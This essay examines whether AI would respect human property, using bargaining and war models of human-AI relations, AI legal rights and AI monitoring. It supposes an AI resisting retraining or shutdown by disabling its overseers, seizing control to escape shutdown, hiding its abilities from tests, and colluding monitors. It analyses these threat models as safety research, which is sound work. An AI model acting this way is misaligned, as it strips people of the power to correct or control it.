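One reason AI might respect people's property is that it needs people. AI runs on chips, in buildings that need electricity, cooling and repairs, and people supply all of these. An AI that killed or ruined the people who do this work would damage itself. But this need protects people only while it lasts, and it gives them a good living only if they can claim enough of what AI gains from their help.

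### What AI cannot yet do for itself

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that an AI that killed everyone in a world like today's would probably doom itself as well. People run the power stations and make the parts that keep the electricity grid working. The chips that AI runs on last about five to seven years. If a data centre's chips last six years and their ages are evenly spread, it would lose half of them in three years without replacements, though the power would probably fail long before then.

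To do without people, AI would need machines that could mine and refine materials, generate electricity and maintain the grid, make chips and chip-making equipment, build and repair data centres, and carry goods between these places. The machines would also have to build their own replacements. According to The Sociable, a technology news site, RAND researchers examined how AI might cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or deliberate heating of the planet, and concluded that in all three cases the AI would have to be able to survive and operate without human maintainers.

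Chip making may be the hardest of these jobs for AI to take over. Each step depends on a few companies, often on different continents, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest circuits. AI Impacts says that much of the necessary knowledge exists only in engineers' heads, and that they learn it from one another through apprenticeship. Other organisations have struggled to copy this knowledge, and even robots with perfect hands would have to learn it.

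An AI could be sure it had learned these skills only by running the whole supply chain itself, which people would notice more easily than a lie about its goals. A commenter on the essay objected that it overstates the difficulties because it doesn't look for ways round them, as an AI would. For instance, AI may not need to practise in secret, since companies will want to automate mines and factories for profit. An AI could also persuade or force skilled workers to keep working until it had learned from them. AI Impacts thinks this would be hard with so many people in so many countries. But an AI that needed only skilled workers would not have this reason to protect everyone else.

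Building data centres still takes a lot of human labour. A large site needs hundreds of electricians for a year or more, according to *The Rural Data Center Revolution* in EC&M, an American trade magazine. In a 2026 survey of American construction firms, 58% said that data centres had increased competition for workers. Scripps News' *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* also cites a hiring platform's estimate that data-centre jobs pay about 32% more than other construction work. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data center build-out creates new stress test for Georgia construction firms* (2026) reports that a shortage of skilled workers limits how fast companies can build, but that a finished data centre employs few people. AI therefore depends on people much more for growth and replacement than for another month of operation. Contractors are also reducing on-site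 work by assembling parts elsewhere first.

Robots could eventually take over this work, but so far people make the robots. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) puts the number of humanoid robots in 2025 at about 10,000, all from factories that people organise. It also considers a scenario, based on a bank's market forecast, with a billion by 2050, which would require the number to double every 18 months for 25 years.

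A robot population could sustain itself only if its members built new robots faster than old ones wore out. Zaccone and colleagues express this condition as

(*r*/*d*) × *e*ᴷᵃ > 1,

where *r* is the number of new robots that each robot adds per year while robots are rare, *d* is the fraction that wear out each year, *a* is the number of robots in billions, and *K* measures how much a larger population raises each robot's output. Suppose each robot adds 0.1 robots a year, a fifth wear out each year, and *K* is 1. The left side starts at 0.5, so the population would shrink without factories run by people. It reaches 1 at about 690 million robots, and a larger population could grow by itself. Nobody has measured *r* or *K*, because no robots yet reproduce in this way. Passing the threshold would not make robots independent either, since people might still be making their chips.

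If machines could do all the work, their numbers might grow quickly. *The industrial explosion* argues that robot factories could copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology, and Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gets a similar figure from data on American industry. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers doubling times of months possible and puts the price of the best humanoid robots at about $100,000. A robot that did $15 worth of work an hour for 20 hours a day would earn back that price in 11 months, not counting power and repairs. Starting from 10,000, a robot population that doubled every year would reach a billion in about 17 years, and one that doubled every three months would reach it in about four years.

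These growth rates apply only once AI can do all the mental work, and they don't show when that will be. From then until robots can do the physical work too, AI might need people more than it does now. *The industrial explosion* describes a first stage in which AI directs human workers and raises physical output tenfold within a few years. People's help might therefore be most valuable shortly before AI can do without it. AI will probably need people for years yet, but not necessarily for decades.

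### A deal that leaves both sides better off

*AGI and war* points out that most of the value of production now goes to people, and much less to machines and natural resources. A conqueror who killed the people would destroy most of what there was to gain. This deterrent weakens as machines take over people's work. Mohseni's bargaining model, published in November 2026, calculates how much AI must need people for them to stay as well off as they were before AI.

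People get a share *x* of one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials, and the AI gets the rest. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full output that it could produce without human labour, institutions or infrastructure. Human labour and institutions need at least a share x̄ to keep going, and the AI produces its full output only if people get that much.

People's payoff from a share *x* of resources is 1 − *e*⁻ˢˣ, where *s* is how productive resources are in their hands. Before AI, they had all the resources and *s* was 1, so their payoff, which Mohseni calls *b*_H, was 1 − 1/*e*, or about 0.63. If AI makes resources ten times as productive for them, the share that leaves them as well off as before, *x*_h, is 0.1.

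Suppose the AI places no value on people's welfare. With all the resources and no human help, it would produce a fraction θ of its full output. If it gives people a share *x* and they keep working, it produces a fraction 1 − *x*. The AI therefore gains from a deal only if *x* is below 1 − θ, while people gain only if *x* is above *x*_h. The share must also be at least x̄. A deal that leaves both sides better off exists only if

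θ < 1 − max(x̄, *x*_h).

With *x*_h = 0.1 and x̄ = 0.05, such a deal is possible while θ is below 0.9. At θ = 0.6, any share between 10% and 40% makes both sides better off. At θ = 0.95, the AI would give up at most 5%, and people's payoff would be 0.39.

| Resources become more productive for people by a factor of | *x*_h | A deal is possible while θ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
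| 100 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

In the last row, x̄ sets the limit, because people would be content with 1% of the resources but need 5% to keep working. The AI's capability doesn't appear in the condition, because a more capable AI produces more both with people and without them. Comparative advantage ensures only that θ is below 1, which doesn't guarantee that the condition holds, because people must add more to the AI's output than it takes to restore their old standard of living.

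The model leaves out time. An AI that needs people today might still count as nearly independent if it could rebuild without them and was willing to wait. Suppose it would produce nothing for five years and its full output from then on, and it values each year's output 1% less than the previous year's. It would keep about 95% of the total value, so θ would be 0.95 and no deal would be possible. If rebuilding had only an 80% chance of success, θ would fall to 0.76 and a deal would be possible again. An AI's doubts about its own untested skills could therefore protect people even if it was very patient.

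### Needed but badly paid

People may still end up worse off when a good deal is possible, because bargaining guarantees them only their disagreement point. In the model, people lose a fraction δ of their payoff from before AI if bargaining fails, whether through fighting or because AI outbids them for land and energy. Each side's gain is the difference between what it gets from the deal and what it would have without one. The deal they reach is the one that maximises

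(people's gain)¹⁻ᵖ × (AI's gain)ᵖ,

where *p*, between 0 and 1, is the AI's bargaining power. It reflects advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit to an offer.

Suppose that the AI can produce nothing alone, and that people would lose half their old payoff if bargaining failed. With *x*_h = 0.1 and x̄ = 0.05 as before, Mohseni's formulas give these deals:

| AI's bargaining power *p* | People's share of resources | People's payoff (0.63 before AI) |
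|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 11% | 0.66 |
| Almost 1 | 5% | 0.39 |

The strongest bargainer pays people just enough to keep them working, which leaves them 38% worse off than before AI, even though the AI can't produce anything without them. They accept because they would be left with 0.32 if bargaining broke down.

Mohseni also worked through an example in which an AI gradually becomes more capable, more independent and a stronger bargainer. People get less than their old payoff once the AI could produce about a third of its output alone, but a deal that benefits both sides remains possible until it could produce two thirds. Such a deal existed in 62% of the 16,384 combinations of values tested, but bargaining produced such a deal in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they aren't probabilities.

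The model doesn't show that real AI will follow this path. Mohseni assumes that more capable AI is also more independent and bargains better, that people have more to lose from a breakdown, and that they can do relatively less damage in return. These assumptions are plausible, but new kinds of work for people might keep appearing, so AI may never stop depending on them. The paper is also new, and other researchers have had little time to look for mistakes in it.

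Rivalry between AI systems would help people bargain. If several systems compete for people's help, they bid up the human share until the winner gains nothing from that help. But no system will offer more than 1 − θ of the resources, which is 40% at θ = 0.6 and 5% at θ = 0.95. Competition raises the share people can get for their help, but it doesn't create a need for that help. Copies of one model, or systems with the same owner, might not bid against each other at all.

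### Threats and bottlenecks

People can also gain leverage from the damage they could do to AI if bargaining failed, for example by cutting off its power or destroying data centres. Mohseni measures this damage, γ, as a fraction of the AI's full output. It adds to the AI's need for people, so a deal that keeps them as well off as before is possible while

(1 − θ) + γ > max(x̄, *x*_h).

If θ is 0.95, the need for people is worth only 0.05, less than the 0.1 they require. If people could also destroy a tenth of the AI's potential output (γ = 0.1), the total would be 0.15, which is enough. But the AI would then be paying people not to harm it, and because it would do better without them, it would have a reason to remove the threat. If the AI's potential output grew tenfold while the damage people could do stayed the same, γ would fall to 0.01 and the total to 0.06, which is again too little.

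*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) is more hopeful. It models a misaligned, greedy AI that is stronger than people and decides whether to trade with them or rob them. The worst outcome requires three conditions to hold at once. The paper builds on research into how strong people have treated weak ones. The strong hold back more when rulers compete with each other, when they have a lasting interest in what the weak produce, or when the weak trade on credit, since nobody can steal goods that don't exist yet. These restraints protect people who produce something the strong want. Moving to a rival AI would not help people if the rival had no use for them.

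An AI's need for human help also benefits suppliers only if nobody can undercut them. Suppose several identical groups can each do a job that the AI needs, and each would have an income of 30 without a deal, down from 63 before AI. If one group asks for 50, another can ask for 49, and so on down to 30. The group that gets the work is then no better off than the others, however essential the job is. Electricians earn more on data centres now because there are too few of them, and they would lose that advantage if enough people trained for the work. A coalition of all the suppliers could hold out for more, but only if no member agreed to take less.

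Chip making is a more promising bottleneck, because the few companies that control it are hard for newcomers to copy. Mohseni notes that the leverage then belongs to those companies, or to the governments that control them. In one calculation, the 5% of the population that controls what the AI needs stays as well off as before until θ exceeds 0.92, even if the AI cares about nobody. The other 95% already need the AI to care about them a great deal at θ = 0.5, because Mohseni assumes that they bargain from a weaker position and would suffer more in a conflict. If their position were as good as the small group's, they would be safe at θ = 0.5 too. Controlling chips can therefore keep some people powerful for a long time, but everyone else depends on how those people treat them.

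### How much an independent AI would have to care

If people have no leverage left, they keep their old standard of living only if the AI values their welfare. Mohseni represents its alignment by α, the weight it puts on people's payoff, and gives the rest of the weight, 1 − α, to its own goal. Its capability, κ, is the amount of its goal it can achieve with all the resources. Leaving people the share *x*_h costs a fully independent AI κ*x*_h of its goal and gives people *b*_H. For the AI to consider this worthwhile, α must be at least

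κ*x*_h/(κ*x*_h + *b*_H).

The minimum approaches perfect alignment as capability grows. With *x*_h = 0.1 and *b*_H = 0.63, it is about 0.61 at κ = 10 and 0.99 at κ = 1,000. If the AI also has nearly all the bargaining power, the minimum is somewhat higher, about 0.73 at κ = 10. The trend matters more than the exact figures, which depend on the units in which we measure the two payoffs, so 0.99 doesn't mean that 99% of an AI's behaviour must be good.

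This result holds only if the AI's goals are insatiable. The value the AI gets from one more unit of resources must grow without limit relative to the value people would get from that unit. An AI that wanted only a million digits of pi would soon have no use for more land. The requirement also stops rising if resources become more productive for people as fast as the AI becomes more capable.

| AI capability κ | Minimum α if resources stay ten times as productive for people | Minimum α if their productivity for people grows in step with κ |
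|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

Two complications raise the requirement. First, an AI might care about a measurable stand-in for people's welfare, such as how satisfied they say they are. If only half of any change in welfare shows up in the measure, an AI with α = 0.9 treats people as an AI with α = 0.82 would. Second, if several AI systems care about people, each would rather that another supported them. The most generous systems give first, so they grow more slowly if growth depends on what each system keeps. Mohseni proves that the human share then eventually falls to *x*_h or lower if even one system with resources cares too little. So one well-aligned AI would not be enough, contrary to what the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggested in 2025.

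### Cheap to keep, or simply left alone

AI might make the world so rich that people's needs became trivial. Mohseni agrees that supporting people would then take only a small share of resources, but an AI that neither needs them nor cares about them would still lose a little by doing so. Wealth therefore helps mainly if the AI cares somewhat about people, because less care is then enough for it to support them. There is also a limit to how far technology can reduce the land, food and energy a person needs, while an AI with an open-ended goal could use any amount.

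Very unequal partners can stay together in nature. Mitochondria, which supply much of a cell's energy, descend from bacteria that began living inside larger cells and have remained there since. But a single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do an essential job they had done. Farm animals have lasted because people want what they provide, but people control their breeding. A similar arrangement with AI would keep people alive without giving them much say in how they lived.

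*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) proposes legal rights for AI. In the discussion below the essay, Barnett argues that people might be safer once they no longer mattered much, because AI would gain less by harming them, even though harming them would become easier. Hardly anyone today has a reason to attack hunter-gatherers, but many people would have one if hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments.

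Barnett considers the objection that people might be more like wild animals, which often die because somebody wants to build on their land. He replies that people could still negotiate and keep agreements, and might enhance their own abilities to keep up. AI systems might also adopt a norm of sparing weaker parties because they will one day be weaker than newer systems. This last reason is weak if an AI expects to upgrade itself or merge with its successors.

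In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects that most people follow norms because they want to fit in, and AI systems may not want that. An AI that didn't care about people would look for profitable ways to harm them and might find some. For example, it could secretly start a pandemic and gain from the upheaval, since AI doesn't get sick. Negotiation might only mean AI systems extorting people, who would have less to offer each year. Barnett answers that AI would create so much wealth that even then people would probably be no worse off than if it had never existed, and that they could still have a comfortable retirement.

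Mohseni accepts Barnett's argument only if the AI can get everything it wants without taking anything from people. In that case, people lose nothing when bargaining fails, even though the AI neither needs them nor cares about them. But an AI with an insatiable goal would want people's land and energy, and could outbid them without violence. Hunter-gatherers are a discouraging precedent, because they lost most of their land to farmers and herders who wanted to use it, and most of those who remain live in places that few farmers wanted.

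People might also want to be able to correct the AI, and the AI must be somewhat aligned to allow this, even if its goal is easy to satisfy. In an extension of the model, the AI has nearly all the bargaining power and can fully achieve its goal, and people value control as much as comfort. The more likely people are to correct the AI, the more it has to care about them before it lets them keep control. The minimum α is 0.17 if they would correct it with a probability of 10%, and 0.67 if they certainly would.

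## Whether law, contracts and treaties could keep the peace

An AI that gains from trading with people might gain even more by robbing them. The same is true among people, who use courts, police and treaties to penalize those who break agreements. Salib and Goldstein think law could do the same between people and AI if it gave AI systems some of the rights companies already have. But law works less well when one party can overpower the court, or expects to be able to soon.

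### Why each side would strike first

Under current law, an AI system belongs to the company that built it. The company may retrain or delete the system at will, and police and courts would help the company if the system resisted. Salib and Goldstein expect companies to retrain or delete even partly misaligned systems, because a system that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80%. A system that can plan ahead would foresee its replacement and try to prevent it. If it harmed only one chief executive, the authorities would step in, so it would do better to disable everyone who could stop it.

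In Salib and Goldstein's model, people and AI can each attack or ignore the other. For people, attacking means shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. The payoffs are those of the earlier prisoner's dilemma multiplied by 1,000, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each instead of the 3,000 each would get if they ignored each other. This result assumes that striking first is better than having to defend. They acknowledge that other games might describe the situation, including one in which each side prefers peace as long as it trusts the other. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest of these games to escape.

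Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. Promising not to delete it might help a little. Suppose the law forbids deletion but lets people make the AI work for them nearly all the time, which gives the AI a payoff of 1,500 and people 3,500. The AI obeys because it would get only 1,000 by fighting. People also do better than if they left the AI alone, which would give them 3,000.

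This peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have only 3,999 to divide, so they could not keep more than 3,000 and also give the AI more than 1,000. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, because everything people give it under this arrangement is a loss to them.

### Many small contracts

Trade avoids this difficulty because both sides gain from it. At present, a customer could take an AI's work and refuse to pay, and the AI could not sue. Even if the customer paid, the AI's owner could confiscate the money. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue, which would remove both obstacles. A summary from the Institute for Law & AI notes that companies and even nation-states already hold such rights, so the law already has ways to deal with powerful parties that are not human.

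A court can enforce a contract for a vaccine, but a contract in which people and AI simply promised not to attack each other would be worthless, because whoever broke it would leave no court to sue in. The proposal therefore relies on a long series of small deals. In its model, each deal is worth 3 to either side, while a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000 and ends all trade. Trading is therefore worth more than attacking if it continues for at least 1,667 deals.

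That figure leaves out discounting, or valuing later income less than present income. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more deals, but this is true only if the AI is very patient. If each deal is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which is less than 5,000 unless *d* is at least 0.9994. With one deal a day, an AI could value next year's income about 20% less than this year's and still prefer trade. With one deal a month, it could discount next year's income by no more than about 0.7%. The choice therefore depends on how much trade brings in each year compared with what an attack would seize. The model also keeps the prize at 5,000 while trade makes both sides richer, although an attacker could presumably seize some of the new wealth too.

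Even if trade is worth more than 5,000, mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by offering to trade. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should offer it only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, that likelihood only has to be above one in six. Salib and Goldstein think law matters here as well, because a rule that everyone knows leads everyone to expect the same behavior from others.

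They intend their proposal for AI systems of moderate power, which have some chance of defeating people but would take a real risk by trying. This range is wide, and could include systems far more intelligent than people as long as human work was still useful to them. The proposal does not cover systems that could reliably overpower everyone, and they accept that it fails once people have nothing left to offer.

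### When patience keeps the peace

The general condition for repeated cooperation shows how the protection weakens as trade shrinks. Let *T* be what a party gets in one round by cheating a partner who cooperates, *R* what each gets if both cooperate, and *P* what each gets if both are hostile. A party's patience is the value it puts on a unit of income in the next round, as a fraction of its value now, allowing for the chance that there will be no next round. If one act of cheating ends cooperation for good, keeping the peace is at least as good as cheating when

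patience ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, this threshold is one half, as before. If the AI comes to need people less and *R* falls to 2, the threshold rises to 0.75. At *R* = 1.2 it is 0.95. At *R* = 1 cooperation is worth no more than hostility, so any party that values the future even slightly less than the present will cheat.

The threat of retaliation fails if the first attack eliminates the victim. Salib and Goldstein mention a possible remedy modelled on the Soviet Dead Hand system, which could launch nuclear missiles after an attack had killed the country's leaders. A similar system could destroy resources valuable to AI after an AI takeover. It would have to survive a clever attacker's attempts to disable it first, and a false alarm could destroy things that people need too.

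Patience can also make an attack more attractive. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that earns 1 unit in each period it operates. In every period, people shut it down for good with probability *p*. The AI can instead take over, which costs *C* and one period's income but makes it safe for ever. If γ is its patience, waiting is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − *p*)) and taking over is worth γ/(1 − γ) − *C*. The AI gains from a takeover if *C* is less than the difference:

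γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − *p*)).

The table gives this break-even cost in periods of income. A negative figure means the AI would keep the peace even if a takeover had no other cost.

| Patience γ | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.2 | 3.7 |
| 0.99 | 8.0 | 48.7 | 89.8 |

A patient AI is more dangerous here because a takeover secures its future income, whereas in the trading model an attack destroys that income. A real AI might face both effects. Suppose that it also earns money from trade, which it would lose by attacking, and that a takeover is free. With γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per period, trade would have to raise its income by 97% to deter an attack. If the risk were 0.1%, 9% would be enough. Protection from shutdown, which does little by itself in Salib and Goldstein's model, could therefore make trade much more effective. However, people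 also rely on shutdown to correct a misaligned system.

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which overstates the appeal of attacking for a system of moderate power. If the attempt had an even chance of failing, and failure meant deletion, the same AI would expect 49.5 units from a free attack and about 50.3 from waiting at a 1% risk of shutdown. The chance of losing can therefore deter an AI from attacking even without trade.

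The risk of shutdown is fixed in the model, but in reality it would depend on how frightened people were. Saklakov argues that if the AI would lose nothing by attacking and both sides know this, no peace can last, because people will try to shut it down before it acts. The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig similarly argues that attempts to keep AI under control could bring about the catastrophe they are meant to prevent, since even a short period in which each side could destroy the other might push them into war. Mossakowski and Grass (2026) endorse this worry in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*. It is a reason to avoid threatening an AI that can already fight, but a weaker objection to controlling systems that are not yet dangerous.

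### Promises from a growing power

War destroys things the two sides could have divided, so there is usually some division both would prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asked why states still fail to agree on one. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms later. Robert Powell developed this idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), which argues that large, rapid shifts of power make agreement impossible.

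Suppose people and an AI have 100 units to divide in each of two years. If they fight a war, each side loses 10 units and the winner keeps everything from then on. People would have an 80% chance of winning this year but only a 10% chance next year. Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 to them. If they wait, they get at most 100 this year, even if the AI gives up everything. Next year, the AI could get 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 by fighting, so it would leave them no more than 20. Waiting is therefore worth at most 120 to people, so they attack now.

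Both sides would prefer an agreement that gave people 80 units each year to an immediate war. People would get 160 in total, and the AI would get 40 instead of the 30 it can expect from war. But in the second year, the AI could get more by fighting than by keeping the agreement. A slower shift in power would remove this problem. If people's chance of winning fell only to 70%, the AI could get just 20 by fighting in the second year, so waiting could be worth up to 180 to people.

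Salib and Goldstein recognise that an AI that is gaining power might provoke a preventive attack, but say the rights they propose would avoid this because trade makes both sides richer. In the example with a rapid shift, trade does make peace possible again if it is worth more than 10 units a year to each side and war would end it. But the trade has to last. If it were worth 10 units this year and nothing next year, because the AI no longer needed people, waiting would be worth at most 130 units to people and they would still attack.

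Their proposals to withhold certain rights address the problem more directly. They would not give AI systems a right to improve themselves or to copy themselves without oversight, since either could shift power suddenly. They also oppose broad privacy rights, which would let AI develop new abilities in secret. They make no firm recommendation on votes and other political rights.

Mohseni studies a milder way for people to act early. After a first period of dealing with AI, they can either halt its development and keep their current terms, or let it become more capable and bargain again. They halt if they expect the next bargain to leave them worse off, even when some later division would have made both sides better off. If the AI could bind itself to a future share, people would not forgo development that could benefit both sides.

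An AI that cared enough about people would not need to bind itself. But if people got a good first bargain, the AI would have to care more about them, because they would have more to lose by letting it grow. In the earlier example, a fully independent AI of capability 10 with nearly all the bargaining power needed an alignment of 0.73 to leave people with their old payoff of 0.63. If halting would leave them with 0.9 instead, they should continue only if its alignment is at least 0.91.

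War can also begin because the sides disagree about who would win. Suppose an AI and people are in dispute over 100 units, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting. If the AI thinks its chance of winning is 70% and people think theirs is 60%, the AI will insist on 60 units and people on 50, which is more than the total available. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2026), Goldstein argues that such failures are especially likely between people and AI, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and nobody can read an AI's intentions from its internal workings. Rapid jumps in capability would add commitment problems. Wars between people also often stay limited because both sides recognise the same stopping points, such as a river or a ban on poison gas, which AI might not recognise.

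Testing might not remove the uncertainty. Mohseni shows that a highly capable AI, aligned or not, may do best to hide its ability if people would halt any AI they knew to be that capable. So people could not treat hiding as proof of bad intentions. If continuing is worth 100 units to the AI and tests catch 80% of attempts to hide, it will try as long as hiding itself sets it back less than 20 units.

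A treaty between people and AI would have to solve both problems. Goldstein suggests better measurement of AI capabilities and a cap on their growth, which resemble the inspections and limits in arms-control agreements. Those agreements have no court to enforce them either, but they can work if each side can detect cheating in time and still has the strength to respond. Mohseni therefore advises people to make any such agreement while they can still halt AI development. A later one would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power and would have to bind a party that might outthink whoever enforced it.

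### Shared law and its enforcers

In *Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson hopes that law can keep the peace even if AI stops needing human work. While AI systems are about as capable as people, he would judge them as a sensible country judges immigrants, by whether they are productive and obey the law. Their values would matter mainly if they could vote to change the law or were unhappy enough to revolt. Once AI becomes far more capable, people would live off what they own, as retirees do. They would not need to care much about what AI systems want if those systems could get it only through trade.

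Relying on law has a practical advantage over relying on shared values, because people can see whether an AI keeps a contract but cannot yet see what its goals are. But a record of good behaviour is little evidence of what the AI will do once it can break the law without consequences. For that stage, Hanson relies on the argument that robbing people would damage the law AI systems share. Suppose an AI would gain 10 units from a robbery and lose 1,000 if that law collapsed. It should hold back if the robbery makes a collapse more likely by over one percentage point. A clear exception that denied legal protection only to people, as colonial powers denied it to Africans, would make a collapse less likely and give the AI less reason to hold back.

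Robbery of one group can continue even when it damages trade for everyone. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and used their property to fund its search for more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchants, because they could not collect a debt from someone the Inquisition had imprisoned. The Inquisition kept the property it had seized, while Portugal lost much of its commercial class.

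There are encouraging cases too. American courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies and of immigrants who cannot vote, and governments seldom tax either group so heavily that its property rights become worthless. Salib and Goldstein attribute this to the trade a government would otherwise lose. But foreign companies can take their business elsewhere, and both they and immigrants may have a home government that will speak up for them. People facing superintelligence might have nowhere else to take their business and no government to speak up for them.

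Giving AI systems property would at least let courts fine them for fraud or for copying themselves illegally. If a fraud would bring in 100 units and the chance of detection is one half, a fine above 200 makes it unprofitable on average. But a fine cannot deter an AI that expects to overthrow the court, so even a legal system that handled every smaller offence well might not prevent a takeover.

In Mohseni's view, binding law only moves the alignment problem to its enforcer. Once people can no longer enforce the law themselves, either another AI must do so or the AI bound by the law must have an internal constraint, which is itself a form of alignment. Law might still make the problem easier. An enforcer that had to respect a written rule about property could be simpler to train and check than one that had to understand human welfare, although it would have to follow the rule even when it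 could gain by breaking it.

### Trade and war between states

Norman Angell's *The Great Illusion* (1910) argued that conquest was no longer profitable, because a modern country's wealth lay in credit and commerce, which an invasion would disrupt. Four years later, the European powers went to war although they traded heavily with each other. Britain was Germany's largest export market. Angell had claimed that war would be futile, not that it was impossible, and the ruinous cost of the First World War largely supports him. The war also shows that governments may fight even when fighting will leave them poorer. German leaders feared that Russia would soon be too strong to defeat, another example of the commitment problem.

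One war is too little evidence to tell whether trade usually helps keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein cite a 1999 review in which studies linking trade with peace outnumbered those finding the opposite by about two to one. They also cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment by Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. Randomisation makes this the best evidence that economic ties can change behaviour, but the experiment measured voting, not violence.

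Most of the other studies are harder to interpret, because countries also trade more with neighbours they don't expect to fight. *Trade Still Follows the Flag* (2004), by Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny, estimated the effects of trade on conflict and conflict on trade together. Conflict reduced trade, but trade no longer appeared to reduce conflict. Other researchers have disputed this, and much depends on how they measure economic dependence.

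*Make Trade Not War?* (2008), by Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig, reports that two countries were less likely to fight if they traded a lot with each other, but more likely to if they traded a lot with the rest of the world, because each then had less to lose from a break with the other. An AI that could buy most of what it needed from other AI systems would similarly have less to lose from a break with people. Trade among AI systems might therefore keep the peace between them while making people easier to do without.

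Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) attributes the mixed record to leaders' expectations about future trade. A state that depends on trade has good reason to keep the peace if it expects the trade to continue, but it has a reason to fight if it expects to be cut off, even if trade is high now. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States until the summer of 1941, when the American government stopped the supply. Japan attacked in December, partly to secure oil fields in Southeast Asia.

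States have seldom been as unequal as people and superintelligence might be. A state that conquered its neighbour usually still wanted the inhabitants to work and pay taxes, and even a very strong state could not expect to replace all human labour with machines. The statistics on trade and war therefore come from a world in which both sides would continue to need people, and they cannot show what happens when one side no longer does.

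Copeland's point about expectations probably carries over to AI better, and it applies to both sides. People who expected AI to stop needing them might attack while they could still win. An AI that relied on human-made chips and expected people to cut off the supply would have a reason like Japan's to seize the factories first. To use the chip supply as leverage without provoking this, people would have to convince the AI that the chips would keep coming as long as it kept the peace. That would be hard to promise if they also planned to replace it with a better-aligned system.

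## Whether AI monitors can keep other AI in check

Laws and treaties can restrain an AI only if somebody notices when it breaks them, and people can't read everything that AI systems write. A thousand agents that each write 5,000 words an hour produce 120 million a day. Reading it all at 250 words a minute would take a thousand people working eight hours a day. An AI monitor can read as fast as the agents write, and a developer that needs more monitors can run more copies.

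Checking work is also often easier than doing it. A sudoku puzzle may take half an hour to solve, but anyone can check the solution in a minute. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, note that using AI to supervise AI has shown promise on tasks of this kind. Sometimes checking is harder, as when a programmer takes minutes to hide a flaw that a reviewer needs days to find. But if checking is usually easier, a monitor could be less capable than the system it watches and still catch most of its misbehaviour. Unlike a rival, it also doesn't have to be strong enough to stop that system, as long as it can alert someone who is.

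### Who watches whom

The monitor can be a weaker system that people already trust. They may trust it because they have tested it for a long time, or because it isn't capable enough to carry out a plot of its own. But a weaker monitor is also easier to fool.

A monitor as capable as the system it watches can follow what that system is doing better than a weaker one can. But people who don't trust the system have little more reason to trust an equally capable monitor, least of all a copy of the same system.

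In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors proposed a third kind of monitor, called Scientist AI. It would have no goals and take no actions of its own. One part would form theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions and state how uncertain its answers were. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would do serious harm. If the estimate exceeded a set limit, the action would not go ahead.

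A monitor without goals would have no reason to collude with the agent. Drexler prefers systems without plans of their own for the same reason. The monitor could still be wrong, and if it had learned from the same data as the agent, it might make the same mistakes. The limit on risk also has to apply to whole plans, not just to single actions. If it allows any action with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, an agent that takes 10,000 independent actions just below the limit has about a 63% chance of causing one. Developers would also have to make sure that training had produced a predictor without goals, and they can't yet confirm this by inspecting it.

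### When the monitor is weaker

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how a monitor's chances change as the system it watches gets stronger. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to prevent misbehaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Pairs of language models played each game, and the results gave every model a chess-style rating in each role. If the Houdini's rating is *d* points above the Guard's, the Guard wins with probability

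1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general capability, measured by the human-vote ratings described earlier. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model could play at all, then rise steadily, and level off once the model played perfectly. Skill at a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern.

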